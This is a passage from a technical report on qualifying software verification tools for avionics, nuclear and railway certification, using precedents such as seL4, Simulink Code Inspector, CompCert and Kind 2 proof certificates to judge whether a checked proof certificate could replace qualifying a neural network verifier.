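At level 1 the check covered every function that the earlier proof had covered. Most of the 26 exceptions were hardware routines that the earlier proof had also left out. Most of the 18 failures at level 2 occurred because the compiler had restructured a loop and the search could not match it to the original. Sewell and colleagues found no compiler errors at either level.

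A complete check therefore required a slower kernel, because level 1 reduces performance by 15% to 20%, depending on the system call. The researchers also rewrote small parts of seL4 to make the proofs work, and had to adjust one of their heuristics each time they changed gcc versions. An applicant who restricts a network to ReLUs so that a verifier can write certificates makes the same kind of trade-off.

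No certification authority was involved in the seL4 project. *Translation Validation for seL4* (2013), a set of slides from the research institute NICTA, describes the project as "Not especially interested in compilers". Its purpose was to confirm that the earlier proof about the C code also applied to the compiled program. The case shows that the output of a large, unmodified compiler can be checked for a real system, but leaves open whether a certification authority would accept such a check.

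### Checkers sold for avionics

Two commercial products come closer to the proposal, because their vendors designed them for DO-178 projects. One is Simulink Code Inspector, which MathWorks launched in 2011. Engineers use MathWorks's Simulink to design control software as block diagrams and its Embedded Coder to generate C code from them. Code Inspector compares that code with the diagram. *MathWorks unveils Simulink Code Inspector, strengthening support for DO-178 certification* (Howard, 2011) reported that the tool was meant to help satisfy DO-178B's objectives for source code verification and traceability.

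MathWorks' *Qualified Code Verification* explains that Simulink Code Inspector checks that every diagram element that should have code has correct code, then flags any code it cannot trace back to the diagram. *What can Simulink Code Inspector do for you?* (Dagen, 2014), an introduction by a MathWorks consultant, says that the company implemented the inspector "completely independently" of Embedded Coder. The inspector does not support every Simulink feature, so engineers have to review the unsupported parts of a design themselves.

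MathWorks' code inspector follows the arrangement in FAQ D.7, in which a qualified tool checks the output of an unqualified code generator. MathWorks sells a kit of documents for qualifying the inspector. The objective is clear, and each inspection produces a report as evidence, but it is less clear whether certification authorities accept that evidence. *Simulink Code Inspector* says that customers "can submit" the reports to authorities, which describes the product's purpose, not an authority's decision. MathWorks also wrote both the generator and the inspector. FAQ D.7 allows this, but an authority may want more proof of their independence than the vendor's word.

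ASTERIOS is a product for designing, generating and running real-time applications. In *ASTERIOS Checker*, its engineers Methni, Ohayon and Thurieau (2020) advocate a certification strategy in which a checker qualified under DO-330 verifies the code generator's output. They argue that this lets applicants use a relatively complex generator at the highest level of certification. Their reasoning resembles the argument for proof certificates, since they want to keep the complicated program and put the qualification effort into the checker.

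Some evidence suggests that aircraft makers use ASTERIOS. CEA-List, the French research institute where it originated, says it has become the reference solution for engine control, braking and inertial navigation systems. CEA's *Asterios Technologies, automated integration of critical embedded applications* (2025) states that the software "has been validated and certified for aeronautics". CEA is an interested party, and its statement is about the software in general, so it does not establish that an authority accepted the checker in place of a qualified generator.

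The best evidence of acceptance in aviation may be Pothon's report that applicants have used the approach successfully for configuration files and databases. He has long experience of certification and no commercial interest in a checker, but he does not name the projects or the authorities. An applicant who wants to rely on this precedent should ask the authority, or a company that has been through the process, for a specific case.

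### Why configuration data works

Pothon attributes the success with configuration data to the form of the output, which can be huge as long as its structure is simple. If engineers can say in advance exactly what the output should contain, they can write exact requirements for its checker. A generator's requirement might be "for this element of the design, produce this sequence of code". The checker's would be "report an error if the code for this element is not exactly this sequence".

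General source code is harder to check in this way. A checker should also report any code that should not be there, which Pothon finds difficult to specify except as a general requirement. Comparing code with a design also misses some of what DO-178C requires, because code that translates the design perfectly may still run too slowly, use too much memory or cause arithmetic overflow. Pothon therefore expects most projects to combine several checking tools with manual review.

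A Farkas certificate resembles configuration data more than source code. Engineers can write an exact requirement for each kind of entry, however long the certificate is. An unnecessary lemma makes the file longer but does not make a false verdict acceptable. In this respect, checking a certificate is easier than the work done by the checkers that vendors already sell. For APTP certificates, the requirements would also have to cover Gurobi, whose behaviour is much harder to specify.

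### Less credit for checked output

Applicants have a strong reason to check a code generator's output. According to Pothon, a checker used only for source code objectives needs TQL-5 at every software level, but a generator whose output nobody verifies would need TQL-1 at level A.

Checking a neural network verifier's proofs offers no such saving, because the checker must be qualified to the same level as the verifier would be. Developers therefore have less commercial reason to build one than they had to build checkers for generated code, and authorities have probably had fewer occasions to consider the question.

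The lower level also earns less credit. Pothon cites another FAQ in DO-330, D.8, under which qualifying a generator can earn credit for some requirements-based tests and some of the checks on those tests. With an unqualified generator, the applicant gets credit only for certain source code objectives and has to run all the tests.

Pothon concludes that the benefits of using a second tool to avoid or reduce qualification are "generally very low", mainly because a checker for generated code is difficult to specify. That reason applies less strongly to certificates. His limit on credit is more important, because it means that the code generator precedent supports only an applicant who keeps the full test programme.

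### Where a verifier differs from a compiler

Even that applicant faces the objection that no later test rechecks the whole of a "holds" verdict, which is a claim about every input in a set. Compiled code, by contrast, is tested after the check, so testing may still reveal an error that the checker missed.

Pothon lists several ways a code generator can fail. It may crash, or produce code that does not compile or that contains misleading comments or unused data. None of these failures endangers the aircraft, because a generator error is dangerous only if it causes the software to miss its requirements and no later step detects the problem.

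A verifier that crashes or writes an unreadable certificate is equally harmless, but later steps are poor at detecting a false verdict. In the Signal example, by contrast, any test that ran the faulty countdown program would expose the compiler bug on the first pass. Structural coverage also ensures that tests run each part of the compiled program at least once. Tests of a network do not cover its behaviour as thoroughly. Even intensive attacks missed the planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench, and simulated encounters would be unlikely to do better.

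The contrast is one of degree. Tests of compiled code also miss errors, as the 325 compiler defects suggest, and nobody can run the averaging function on every pair of inputs. The precedent's logic still holds despite the objection, because a correct checker rejects every wrong translation or false verdict. But an authority that accepts a TQL-5 inspector for generated code can count on later tests to catch some of the errors the inspector misses. It has much less protection against a certificate checker's mistakes, so it could reasonably ask for stronger evidence that the checker is sound than TQL-5's black-box tests provide.

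An applicant can partly make up for the missing filter by using a second checker, written by other people. The certificate is a file, so the second checker can examine it at any time. This takes far less effort than a second verifier because the checker does not have to search for anything. Pothon acknowledges that extra tools may help find errors even when they are unqualified and earn no credit.

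The objection is much stronger against an applicant who wants to drop tests, and there the difference between a program and a verdict does weaken the precedent. Later checks would catch even fewer errors, and none of these cases supports dropping tests. Nuclear Electric had a second protection system, seL4 was never submitted to an authority, and an applicant who uses an unqualified code generator gets no reduction in testing.

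A neural network verifier also plays a different role from a compiler. In the scheme of Pnueli and colleagues, the compiler makes the product, the analyser proves something about it, and the proof checker confirms the proof. The verifier makes no product, so its counterpart is the analyser. For MathWorks, the tool to be qualified is the program that performs the whole comparison, and for Methni and colleagues it is their verification tool. These cases support leaving the tool that makes the product unqualified, but an applicant with a Marabou certificate is asking the authority to leave the prover unqualified too and rely on the proof checker alone.

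## CompCert: a proved tool that was still qualified

An authority that relies on the proof checker alone will want to know that the checker is correct. The applicant could prove this mathematically, but the precedent of CompCert, a compiler for the C language, suggests that the checker may still need to be qualified. Xavier Leroy of the French research institute Inria and his colleagues proved that CompCert translates correctly, and the German company AbsInt has sold it since 2015. The known nuclear and aviation projects that claimed credit for using it relied on qualification as well as the proof.

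### What the theorem covers

*CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016) states the theorem in terms of observable behaviour, meaning a program's inputs and outputs and whether it ends normally, ends in an error or runs forever. If the compiler finishes without reporting an error, the compiled program can do only what the source program allows, except that the compiler may replace undefined behaviour with something more definite.

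For example, a C program might add the results of two functions, f and g, each of which prints its own name. The C language does not specify which function runs first, so the program may print "fg" or "gf". CompCert always runs g first, so the compiled program can only print "gf", and CompCert's correctness theorem permits this.

In the second example, a program writes to the third element of a two-element array. C leaves the result undefined. The compiled program might end normally, or it might overwrite a return address and continue unpredictably. The theorem permits either outcome here too, so an applicant needs separate evidence that the source code contains no such errors.

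The researchers proved the result for each of 15 compilation passes and then joined the proofs. They wrote the proofs in Coq (since renamed Rocq), a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof. The full proof took six person-years and runs to 100,000 lines.

CompCert's theorem applies only when the compiler finishes without an error, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. Similarly, a certificate checker that rejected every certificate would be sound. A soundness proof therefore does not show that a checker is useful.

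### Unproved searches with proved checks

CompCert also contains unproved code, including part of its register allocator. A processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage, so the compiler has to decide which values to keep in them and when to reuse them. Leroy and colleagues list this among the compilation problems that are "essentially NP-complete", so compilers rely on complicated heuristics. According to the CompCert website, version 2.0, released in June 2013, introduced a register allocator based on "a posteriori validation". An unproved program chooses the registers, and a proved validator checks the choice during every compilation.

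Suppose a program contains these two lines, with a in register 1 and b in register 2, and needs both results later.

```
x := a + b
y := a - b
```

If the allocator puts x in register 1, the first instruction overwrites a, and the second computes x − b instead of a − b. A validator can catch this by working backwards. For y to be right, register 1 must contain a before the second instruction, but the first instruction has put x there. The validator rejects the allocation and the compiler reports an error. If the allocator puts x in register 3 instead, the validator accepts the allocation. Neither check depends on how the allocator chose the register.

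*How much is a mechanized proof worth, certification-wise?* (Leroy, 2014), a talk about the aircraft industry's reaction to CompCert, marks three parts of the compiler as unproved but needing no verification: register allocation, type reconstruction, and the heuristics that put the code into a linear order. A bug in any of them can stop a compilation but cannot produce a wrong program.

CompCert's allocator and validator divide the work in the same way as a neural network verifier and its checker, but inside a single tool. This is good evidence that the design works in a product engineers use. It is weaker as regulatory precedent, because an applicant who qualifies CompCert qualifies the allocator and the validator together and never has to ask an authority to exempt the allocator.

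### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem depends on formal descriptions of C and of the processor's assembly language, and a mistake in either could leave the proof valid but worthless. Leroy (2016) writes in *Formally Verifying a Compiler*, "A formal verification is as good as the specifications it uses." CompCert includes an interpreter, proved in Coq, that runs C programs according to the formal description, so engineers can test whether the description matches their understanding of C.

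Some steps before and after the proved passes also fall outside the theorem. An external preprocessor first expands the source files, and CompCert then parses them into its internal form. The developers have proved more of this stage over time, adding a verified parser in 2014, a verified type checker in 2015 and a formal treatment of bit fields in 2021. The release notes for July 2023 still list fixes to "minor issues in the unverified C front-end".

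At the output end, the theorem stops at CompCert's internal representation of the assembly code. An ordinary assembler and linker then turn the printed code into an executable. AbsInt wrote a separate program, Valex, to check the result after each run. CompCert saves its internal assembly code to a file, and Valex disassembles the executable and compares the two. Valex checks that every compiled function is present with matching instructions, that variables have the right sizes and initial values, and that each name refers to the same address throughout. Valex is not itself proved, and the versions AbsInt describes handle only PowerPC executables.

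The remaining gap is in CompCert itself. The theorem is about functions written in Coq's own language, but engineers run an executable produced from them in two steps. A Coq feature called extraction translates the functions into OCaml, and the OCaml compiler compiles the result. Leroy and colleagues accept that an applicant may have to justify both steps at the highest assurance levels. They were experimenting with running CompCert inside Coq, which avoids both steps. This was much slower, but fast enough to check selected compilations.

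### MTU's engines for nuclear plants

MTU Friedrichshafen makes diesel engines for emergency generators at nuclear power plants. If the grid fails, the generators may have to power the systems that control and cool the reactor core. A digital control unit keeps each engine stopped or running at the required speed. According to AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert*, MTU qualified CompCert in November 2017 under IEC 60880 for nuclear software (category A, the most critical) and IEC 61508-3 for safety-related software in general.

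In *CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018), MTU's engineers describe the work with AbsInt and CompCert's developers. MTU had previously used a conventional, long-used compiler. New bugs still appeared occasionally, and MTU had to evaluate each one and sometimes change its code and review checklists. It also kept the compiler's optimisations off to reduce risk. With CompCert it could turn optimisation on, which cut the worst-case response time by about 28%.

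MTU accepts a critical tool only if the developer followed a structured process, users have had good experience with the tool, and validation shows that it works reliably. It applied the same three criteria to CompCert. CompCert's correctness theorem contributed to the validation, but only for the middle of the toolchain.

| Step | Program | Does the theorem cover it? | MTU's other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
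| Preprocessing | gcc | No | A test suite tailored to the few features that MTU's coding rules allow, and a rule checker to enforce them |
| Parsing | CompCert | In part | A public validation suite |
| Translation from C to assembly | CompCert | Yes, for source code without undefined behaviour | Analysis by Astrée, a tool that can prove the absence of runtime errors |
| Assembling and linking | gcc | No | Record of use, the validation suite and Valex |
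| The finished control software | All of the above | No | Tests on a simulator and on a real engine |

Astrée and Valex supported the argument, so they needed qualification too, and MTU used the same strategy for them. MTU therefore qualified all three tools, even though CompCert was proved.

MTU also kept its functional tests. Kästner and colleagues say that the simulator and engine tests together cover every aspect of the system's functional requirements. They suggest in their introduction that CompCert could reduce testing of the executable, but they do not report that MTU dropped any tests.

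The paper is useful evidence because the tool's user helped write it. However, MTU used its own criteria for qualifying tools, and the paper does not name the body that certified the control software or describe how that body assessed the proof. It also gives no separate argument that extraction is correct. The validation suite ran the extracted compiler, so it would have exposed some extraction errors, but it could not cover all programs, as the theorem does.

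### From Airbus's experiment to the ATR computer

Airbus had considered how to use CompCert several years earlier. In *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software* (Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues), Airbus engineers and Leroy describe the company's existing process for level A software, which relied on an unqualified compiler. Airbus had bought that compiler and did not know its internal design, so it could not practically qualify it, and checking all the compiled code would have been too slow and expensive.

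Airbus therefore made the output easy to check. Its flight control software consists of many copies of a limited set of blocks, such as filters, delays and arithmetic operations. With optimisation off, the compiler translated each kind of block into one of a few known patterns of instructions. Engineers tested each pattern thoroughly, then confirmed automatically that every block in the compiled program matched a tested pattern.

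This supports the first premise of the certificate proposal better than the commercial checkers do. Airbus left a complicated tool unqualified at level A and verified its output by a simple comparison. The paper presents this as Airbus's working method for meeting DO-178B, so authorities had presumably accepted it, though it does not describe any authority's decision. Airbus also ran the compiled software on its target computer in integration tests, which gave it another chance to find errors.

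The method made the software slower. On about 2,500 files from a prototype close to real flight control software, CompCert reduced the estimated worst-case execution time by 12% and code size by about 26%. But optimised code no longer follows fixed patterns, so Airbus would have lost its simple check.

Bedin França and colleagues saw two ways to use CompCert's proof. Airbus could qualify the compiler as a level A development tool, but they called this "very arduous" and expected that winning the authorities' trust would take intensive effort. Or it could use the proofs in automatic analyses showing that CompCert had compiled a particular program correctly, without qualifying the whole compiler. The second option is closer to checking a proof certificate, but the only public aviation case took the first.

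That case is the new version of the Multi-Function Computer on the ATR 42 and 72, two regional turboprops. In March 2026 the CompCert project announced that the compiler had been qualified for this computer. According to the project, this was the first time that using a compiler could earn certification credit for critical avionics software under DO-178C, DO-333 and DO-330. The project called the qualification "a huge effort" by AbsInt, with guidance from Airbus.

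AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) states that CompCert supports the objective of verifying that the object code preserves properties of the source code. It says formal verification of the source code can therefore replace some of the object code tests that would otherwise show robustness and compliance with the low-level requirements.

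If ATR did drop tests on this basis, the case goes further than any precedent for checked output. It would also fit Pothon's reading of DO-330, that only a qualified code generator can earn credit for testing. But AbsInt says only that test effort "can be reduced" and doesn't say which tests, if any, ATR left out.

Neither announcement gives the computer's software level, CompCert's TQL or the authority involved. The TQL would help show how much evidence the authority wanted beyond the theorem. Since a compiler is a criterion 1 tool, its TQL should be TQL-1, TQL-2 or TQL-3, depending on how critical the software is. AbsInt uses the phrase "the highest assurance levels" to describe the kit of documents and tests it sells to support qualification, so the phrase does not settle the ATR computer's software level.

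Airbus, ATR and EASA do not appear to have published accounts of the qualification, so the credited objective and the claim about testing rest on statements by AbsInt, which sells the compiler. The CompCert project repeats the claim of credit, but it is not an independent source, because it refers readers to AbsInt's press release and has a licensing agreement with the company. There is no particular reason to doubt that the qualification took place, but an applicant citing it to an authority would need ATR or AbsInt to supply the details.

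### Leroy's assessment and the outcome

In 2014 Leroy called the certification value of CompCert's proof "a very hypothetical question". He said that nobody had tried to qualify a C compiler and that doing so might not be economically viable. He warned other researchers that the aircraft industry would ask for a certification plan, and that "It's proved in Coq!" would not be an answer. He concluded that a formal verification can contribute to a certification but is not one itself.

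He was too cautious about whether anyone would attempt it, since MTU qualified CompCert three years later, but he was right about the role of the proof. For the unproved parts, he suggested a validation tool for the assembler and linker, and either testing or further proof for the front end, which was close to what MTU did.

The most useful part of the talk for an applicant is its account of how a proof fits into the DO-330 process. Leroy matched Coq specifications to parts of the high-level requirements, Coq functions to parts of the low-level requirements, and Coq proofs to an automated verification activity. He argued that, because of the proof, the applicant would not have to discuss the intermediate languages, compilation algorithms or optimisations. That would avoid a lot of work, especially as he thought traditional testing could not validate optimisations.

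But he also found conflicts between the two traditions. A soundness proof does not meet DO-178's requirement for evidence that the software has no unintended functions. Certifiers prefer different teams to develop and verify a program, whereas proof writers like to define something and immediately prove facts about it. A small research group that writes a checker and its proof together would face the same objection.

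Leroy's views on Coq are encouraging for the certificate proposal. He reported that the industry liked Coq's architecture, in which Coq produces a proof that a separate program can check. He thought that several independent checkers would be "a big plus", and said that coqchk, a program for rechecking Coq's work, needed improvement. Since version 3.5 of CompCert, released in February 2019, coqchk has been able to recheck the entire development.

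He was much less positive about extraction, which he called "highly suspect", and he thought someone would probably have to review the extracted code by hand. OCaml itself worried him less. KCG6, the code generator in the SCADE design tool, used a simplified version of OCaml and had passed a level A qualification. AbsInt did not say in its announcement how the ATR qualification dealt with extraction, so the question remains open for anyone who plans to extract a checker from a Coq proof.

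Leroy spoke about CompCert again in 2015, at a Dagstuhl seminar where participants were trying to work out how to qualify formal methods tools. In *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools (Dagstuhl Seminar 15182)*, Cofer, Klein and colleagues (2015) expected qualifying formal verification tools to "pose unique challenges". Nothing in CompCert's later history suggests that proving a tool correct removes the question of how to qualify it.

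### What a proof would earn for a checker

CompCert was still qualified because Section 12.2.1 of DO-178C exempts a tool when someone verifies its output, and a theorem about the tool does not check what it produced in a particular run. The theorem is a reason to trust the tool, which is the kind of evidence qualification is meant to collect. An applicant with a proved checker would therefore still have to qualify it, and should present the theorem as part of the qualification.

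This should take much less work than it did for CompCert, because a checker needs only TQL-5 or TQL-4, even at software level A. Its task is also far simpler than compiling C. For a Farkas certificate, the proof has to cover some arithmetic, a fixed list of rules and the structure of a tree.

How much the theorem helps depends on the tool qualification level. At TQL-5, the applicant would still have to run the black-box tests, but the theorem would be a good answer to an authority worried that no later tests would catch the checker's mistakes. The black-box tests would also have to show that the checker accepts valid certificates, which a soundness theorem does not guarantee.

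At TQL-4 the applicant could use the theorem for more of the required verification, because Leroy's matching of proofs to verification activities would help show that the checker meets its detailed requirements. But this level also raises the question of whether to qualify the tools used to prove and build the checker, which include Coq, extraction and the OCaml compiler. An applicant might reasonably decide that ordinary reviews and tests of a small program would take less effort than justifying all three.

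The nuclear case adds a requirement for a record of good user experience, which MTU wanted as well as a structured development process and validation. By the time MTU published its account, CompCert had for more than five years covered the C constructs MTU needed. This requirement would be hard for a new checker to meet because it would have no such record, however good its proof.

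## Proof checkers in place of qualified solvers

A new checker would lack such a record, but one research team has tried to qualify a proof checker in place of the program that finds the proofs. From 2014 to 2016, NASA paid Rockwell Collins, with the University of Iowa as subcontractor, to study how applicants could qualify formal methods tools under DO-330. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, such tools had rarely been qualified before, and the FAA encouraged the study. Lucas Wagner led the study with Darren Cofer and Konrad Slind at Rockwell Collins and Cesare Tinelli and Alain Mebsout at Iowa.

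The test case was Kind 2, an open-source model checker from the University of Iowa. Users describe a control system in Lustre, a language for reactive systems, and state a property that must hold at every step. Kind 2 either prints a sequence of inputs that breaks the property or reports that no such sequence exists.

The team prepared a conventional qualification package for Kind 2. In a second approach, Kind 2 produced a proof with each positive answer, and the team examined whether an applicant could qualify the proof checker "in lieu of qualifying the model checker itself", as Wagner and colleagues put it. The second approach is the certificate proposal applied to a conventional verifier instead of one for neural networks.

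The team concluded that the second route was feasible, but NASA calls the work a "simulated qualification", and no authority ruled on either route. NASA published the reports and the case study material to help authorities and applicants. The FAA's encouragement shows that the agency was interested in the question, but not that it accepted the team's conclusion.

There was also little practice to compare the study with. In *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, Moy (2017), who works for AdaCore, reported that no avionics project had yet acknowledged using DO-333, five years after its adoption. He attributed this to the lack of a general consensus about how to apply it.

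The proof checker would need the same qualification level as the model checker, as is also the case with a neural network verifier. Qualifying the proof checker instead therefore saves effort only if it is easier to specify and test than the model checker, or changes less often.

Model checkers change often. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a different model checker, lists what its developers would need to qualify it under DO-330: operational requirements, a verification plan, a process for reporting and resolving faults, and configuration management that keeps engineers on the qualified version. ESBMC has not been through this qualification, and each release that changes what the tool can do may require requalification.

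Two NASA researchers, Xia and DiVito, proposed something similar a decade before the study. *Software Certification for Temporal Properties With Affordable Tool Qualification* (2005) considers programs that come with evidence of their own safety for the customer to check. In one version of this scheme, the customer checks the evidence with a model checker, which then belongs to the trusted base and is expensive to qualify. Xia and DiVito proposed adding proofs to the evidence so that a much simpler model checker would be enough. APTP certificates for neural networks have the problem they wanted to solve, because the checker still needs Gurobi to finish the search.

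### A solver qualified for Airbus

Qualifying the solver itself can be practical if the solver is small. *Issues, challenges and opportunities in the qualification of formal method tools* (Tinelli, 2015) describes the qualification of Alt-Ergo for Airbus, which wanted to use it in verifying C code for the A350. Alt-Ergo is an SMT solver, a general-purpose logic solver of the same type as cvc5 and Z3.

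The qualification package contained a 65-page description of the qualified modules and their inference rules, along with about 600 tests. The developers switched off every feature the package did not cover. The work took two or three person-months, and Tinelli notes that it has to be redone for any later version. He does not say how an authority assessed the package.

Alt-Ergo was an unusually good candidate for qualification. It had only about 10,000 lines of code, which closely followed a formal description of its method, and researchers had proved its core correct in Coq. The major SMT solvers have 100,000 to 250,000 lines, and Tinelli considered the traditional qualification process infeasible for them.

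Neural network verifiers are closer to Alt-Ergo in size, although they depend on much larger external libraries. The Alt-Ergo case therefore gives some support for directly qualifying a single frozen version of a modestly sized verifier.

### From Kind 2's answer to a checked proof

A neural network verifier analyzes one pass through a network, whereas Kind 2 deals with control systems, which run indefinitely. It therefore proves properties by induction, as the validator for Signal programs does.

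Suppose a counter starts at 0, goes up by 1 at each step, and returns to 0 after 2. It never reaches 5, since it only takes the values 0, 1 and 2, but the simplest induction fails to prove this property. The induction would have to show that a counter that is not at 5 now cannot be at 5 after the next step. A counter at 4 would go to 5, and the property by itself does not exclude 4.

Kind 2 can solve this in two ways. It can look further back and assume that the last three values all differed from 5. To reach 5, the counter would have to pass through 3 and then 4, but no value leads to 3 because the counter returns to 0 after 2. It can also prove the stronger statement that the counter is always between 0 and 2, which implies the property.

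Either way, the certificate consists of a number k and a k-inductive invariant, which is a statement that implies the property and can be proved by induction that looks back k steps. Checking the certificate means confirming three claims, which the table gives for the counter.

| Claim | k = 3, "the counter is not at 5" | k = 1, "the counter is between 0 and 2" |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is true for the first k values | 0, 1 and 2 are all different from 5 | 0 is between 0 and 2 |
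| If it is true for k values in a row, it is true for the next | Three values other than 5 cannot lead to 5 | 0 leads to 1, 1 to 2, and 2 to 0 |
| It implies the property | It is the property | A number between 0 and 2 is not 5 |

In *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, Mebsout and Tinelli use such pairs to summarise the work of several search methods that Kind 2 runs at the same time. The check does not depend on which method succeeded.

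For a realistic system, the statement may combine hundreds of smaller ones, and confirming the three claims then takes a solver. Kind 2 passes them to CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, which has to show for each claim that no values of the variables make it false. The result is another "holds" verdict from a large program, so CVC4 has to write a proof of each claim too. Kind 2 joins the three proofs with a rule for induction and puts the result in one file.

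The last program in the chain is the LFSC checker. LFSC is a language for writing proofs and the rules they may use, such as the rule that if a = b and b = c, then a = c. The checker reads the rules from separate files and confirms that every step of the proof follows one of them.

In 2016 the checker had 5,300 lines of C++, and the rules were another 444 lines. A reviewer can reasonably read 444 lines carefully.

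### The 2016 experiment

Mebsout and Tinelli tested the chain on academic models and a smaller set of industrial ones, including railway and aerospace controllers. They used only models whose properties Kind 2 could prove within five minutes. The chain produced and checked a proof of the property for around 80% of them. The whole process, including an additional proof about translation, took at most ten times as long as proving the property.

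Much of the engineering went into making the certificates smaller. Kind 2 first uses the solver to find which parts of the statement the proof used, and discards the rest. It then starts again from the property alone and adds back a part only when the induction fails without it. This shrank the statement for 42% of the benchmarks, by an average of 74%. In one case Kind 2 removed 236 of 243 parts.

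Kind 2 also tries to reduce k, because the work of checking grows with the square of k. In one certificate, it reduced k from 36 to 2. In Tinelli's preliminary results from 2015, checking the certificates for three difficult models with Z3 took between 2.5 and 3.3 times as long as the original model checking, with k at 26, 41 and 52. The slowest check took almost three hours. Checking Marabou's proofs for the CORA network can also take longer than finding the answer.

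### Steps accepted without proof

The figure of 80% overstates how much the LFSC checker had verified. CVC4 could not yet produce proofs for its preprocessing or some of its arithmetic, so it filled the gaps with a rule called trust_f, which accepts any formula without proof. Mebsout and Tinelli describe the rule as unsound and call it a temporary limitation.

Mebsout and Tinelli (2016) give an example in their conference slides that shows how much the trust_f rule can leave unproved. They take a small Lustre program that detects when a signal switches on, and prove that its output is off whenever the signal is off. The proof has a part for each of the three claims. In every part, CVC4 uses trust_f to assert the formula "false" and derives the contradiction from that, without using any fact about the program.

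The property is true, and CVC4 probably established it during preprocessing. But the LFSC checker would accept the same steps as a proof of any property, even a false one, so the applicant would still be trusting CVC4 for this example.

An applicant could delete trust_f from the rule files so that the checker would reject every proof that used it. Mebsout and Tinelli do not report how many of their proofs would still pass. Picid's developers could report the equivalent number for their proofs, because Carcara reports proofs with holes separately.

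A newer version of the chain, which uses cvc5 instead of CVC4, still leaves holes in its proofs by default, according to *Proof Certificates*, a page of Kind 2's documentation. An option makes the holes smaller, though probably more numerous. The resulting proofs are orders of magnitude larger, and they take longer to check.

According to the same page, a full run of the LFSC checker prints "success" three times. If the file contains only the proof of the property and nothing about the translation, the checker prints "success" once but still returns the exit code for success. An automated process that checked only the exit code would miss the difference. The Tool Operational Requirements for a certificate checker should therefore define exactly what an acceptance means.

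Tinelli had doubted from the start that a model checker could write complete proofs. In the abstract of his 2015 talk, *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools*, he calls moving the whole burden to a simple checker "not realistic" because making every part of a model checker write proofs would take too much work and fully detailed certificates would be too large. He suggests hybrid approaches instead, proving some components of the model checker correct and having the others write proofs.

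His first reason has held up well for Kind 2 but is less of an obstacle for Marabou, whose search needs only a few kinds of proof step. His second reason applies to both.

### Comparing two translations

Even a complete LFSC proof would apply only to the formulas inside Kind 2, not to the original Lustre program. Kind 2's front end translates the program into formulas and simplifies them. If the front end omitted a line of the program, the model checker could still produce a valid proof, but it would be about a different system.

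Mebsout and Tinelli decided that proving Kind 2's front end correct would take too much effort, so they used the translator in JKind, another Lustre model checker, as a second translator. A different team, at Rockwell Collins, wrote JKind in Java, whereas Kind 2 is written in OCaml.

The method works as follows:

1. Each front end translates the same Lustre program into formulas.
2. Kind 2 builds a combined system that gives both translations the same inputs.
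3. Its core tries to prove that, at every step, the property is either true in both translations or false in both.
4. If it succeeds, it writes a certificate for this result as well, and CVC4 and the LFSC checker process it like the first one.

The comparison covers every possible sequence of inputs, so it is much stronger than running both translations on test cases. About 60% of the benchmarks completed the whole chain, including this second proof. The two main bottlenecks were the comparison and the simplification of certificates.

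The second certificate proves less than the word "equivalence" suggests. The first certificate already shows that the property is always true in Kind 2's translation. If the property has the same truth value in JKind's translation, it must always be true there too. Together, the certificates therefore show only that the property holds in both translations.

This is enough to catch an error in one front end that hides a violation, but only if the other front end preserves the violation. Mebsout and Tinelli assume that the two tools have no "identical defects", but different defects can also hide the same violation.

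Suppose the engineers' counter returns to 0 after 6, so it reaches 5. If one front end misreads the 6 as a 3 and the other as a 4, the counter never reaches 5 in either translation. The property is true in both, so the comparison succeeds and the chain certifies a false claim.

A stricter comparison would require both translations to produce the same outputs, and would expose this pair of errors as soon as one counter went to 4 and the other to 0. Mebsout and Tinelli considered that unnecessarily strict, because two correct translations may differ in ways that don't affect the property. An applicant who has to defend a safety case may prefer the stricter version wherever the translators allow it.

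Kind 2 also supplies both sets of formulas being compared. It extracts JKind's formulas from a file that JKind writes and puts them into the proof with its own. The LFSC checker reads only the proof, not the Lustre program. Somebody therefore has to confirm that the proof contains the formulas JKind produced, which a simple text comparison could probably do.

Tinelli's talk lists what a user of a model checker must trust with and without certificates. The table adapts his lists to the finished chain and assumes complete proofs.

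| What has to be right | Kind 2 alone | Kind 2 with both certificates |
|---|---|---|
| The model and property, as descriptions of the real system | Yes | Yes |
| The translation from Lustre | Kind 2's translation | At least one translation must preserve any violation |
| The search methods and the code that implements them | Yes | No |
| Outside solvers and libraries | Yes | No |
| The proof rules | Not used | Yes |
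| The checker | Not used | Yes |
| Compilation and execution | Of Kind 2 and its solvers | Of the checker |

The model and the property need the same review whether a team qualifies the verifier or checks its proofs. Checking proofs reduces the work most for the search methods and the outside solvers, which are the parts that change most often.

The row on translation is the hardest to defend to an authority because it relies on two unqualified programs agreeing. In their slides, Mebsout and Tinelli compare the method to the verification of "multiple-version dissimilar software" in section 12.3.2 of DO-178C. That section concerns several versions of airborne software, and Pothon discusses how tools differ from such software. He gives no credit for agreement between unqualified tools, and an authority that took the same view could ask the applicant to qualify one of the two front ends along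 with the checker.

That would still be less work than qualifying a whole model checker. A ReLU network would take even less work, because its file contains little more than layer sizes and weights, and a qualified checker could read it directly.

### Railway signalling

Prover Technology and Systerel, which supply formal verification to the railway signalling industry, used this kind of comparison before Kind 2 did. Mebsout and Tinelli credit it to Prover Technology's tool chain and the Systerel Smart Solver. They describe their own comparison as weaker than the earlier ones because it requires agreement only on the property, so the railway tools may catch errors that Kind 2's chain would miss.

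EN 50128, which covers software for railway control and protection, was long the standard for these tools, until EN 50716 replaced it in 2023. EN 50128 divides support tools into three classes according to the harm they could do.

| Class | What the tool could do wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing that reaches the executable code | A text editor |
| T2 | Fail to reveal a defect, but not create one | A test tool or a model checker |
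| T3 | Put an error into the executable code | A compiler |

T2 corresponds roughly to the aviation class for tools that could miss an error, and T3 to the class for tools that could insert one. For both, the supplier must justify the choice of tool, identify how its output could be wrong, and describe the measures that avoid or handle those failures. For T3 tools, the supplier must also show that the output conforms to the tool's specification or that any failures in the output will be detected.

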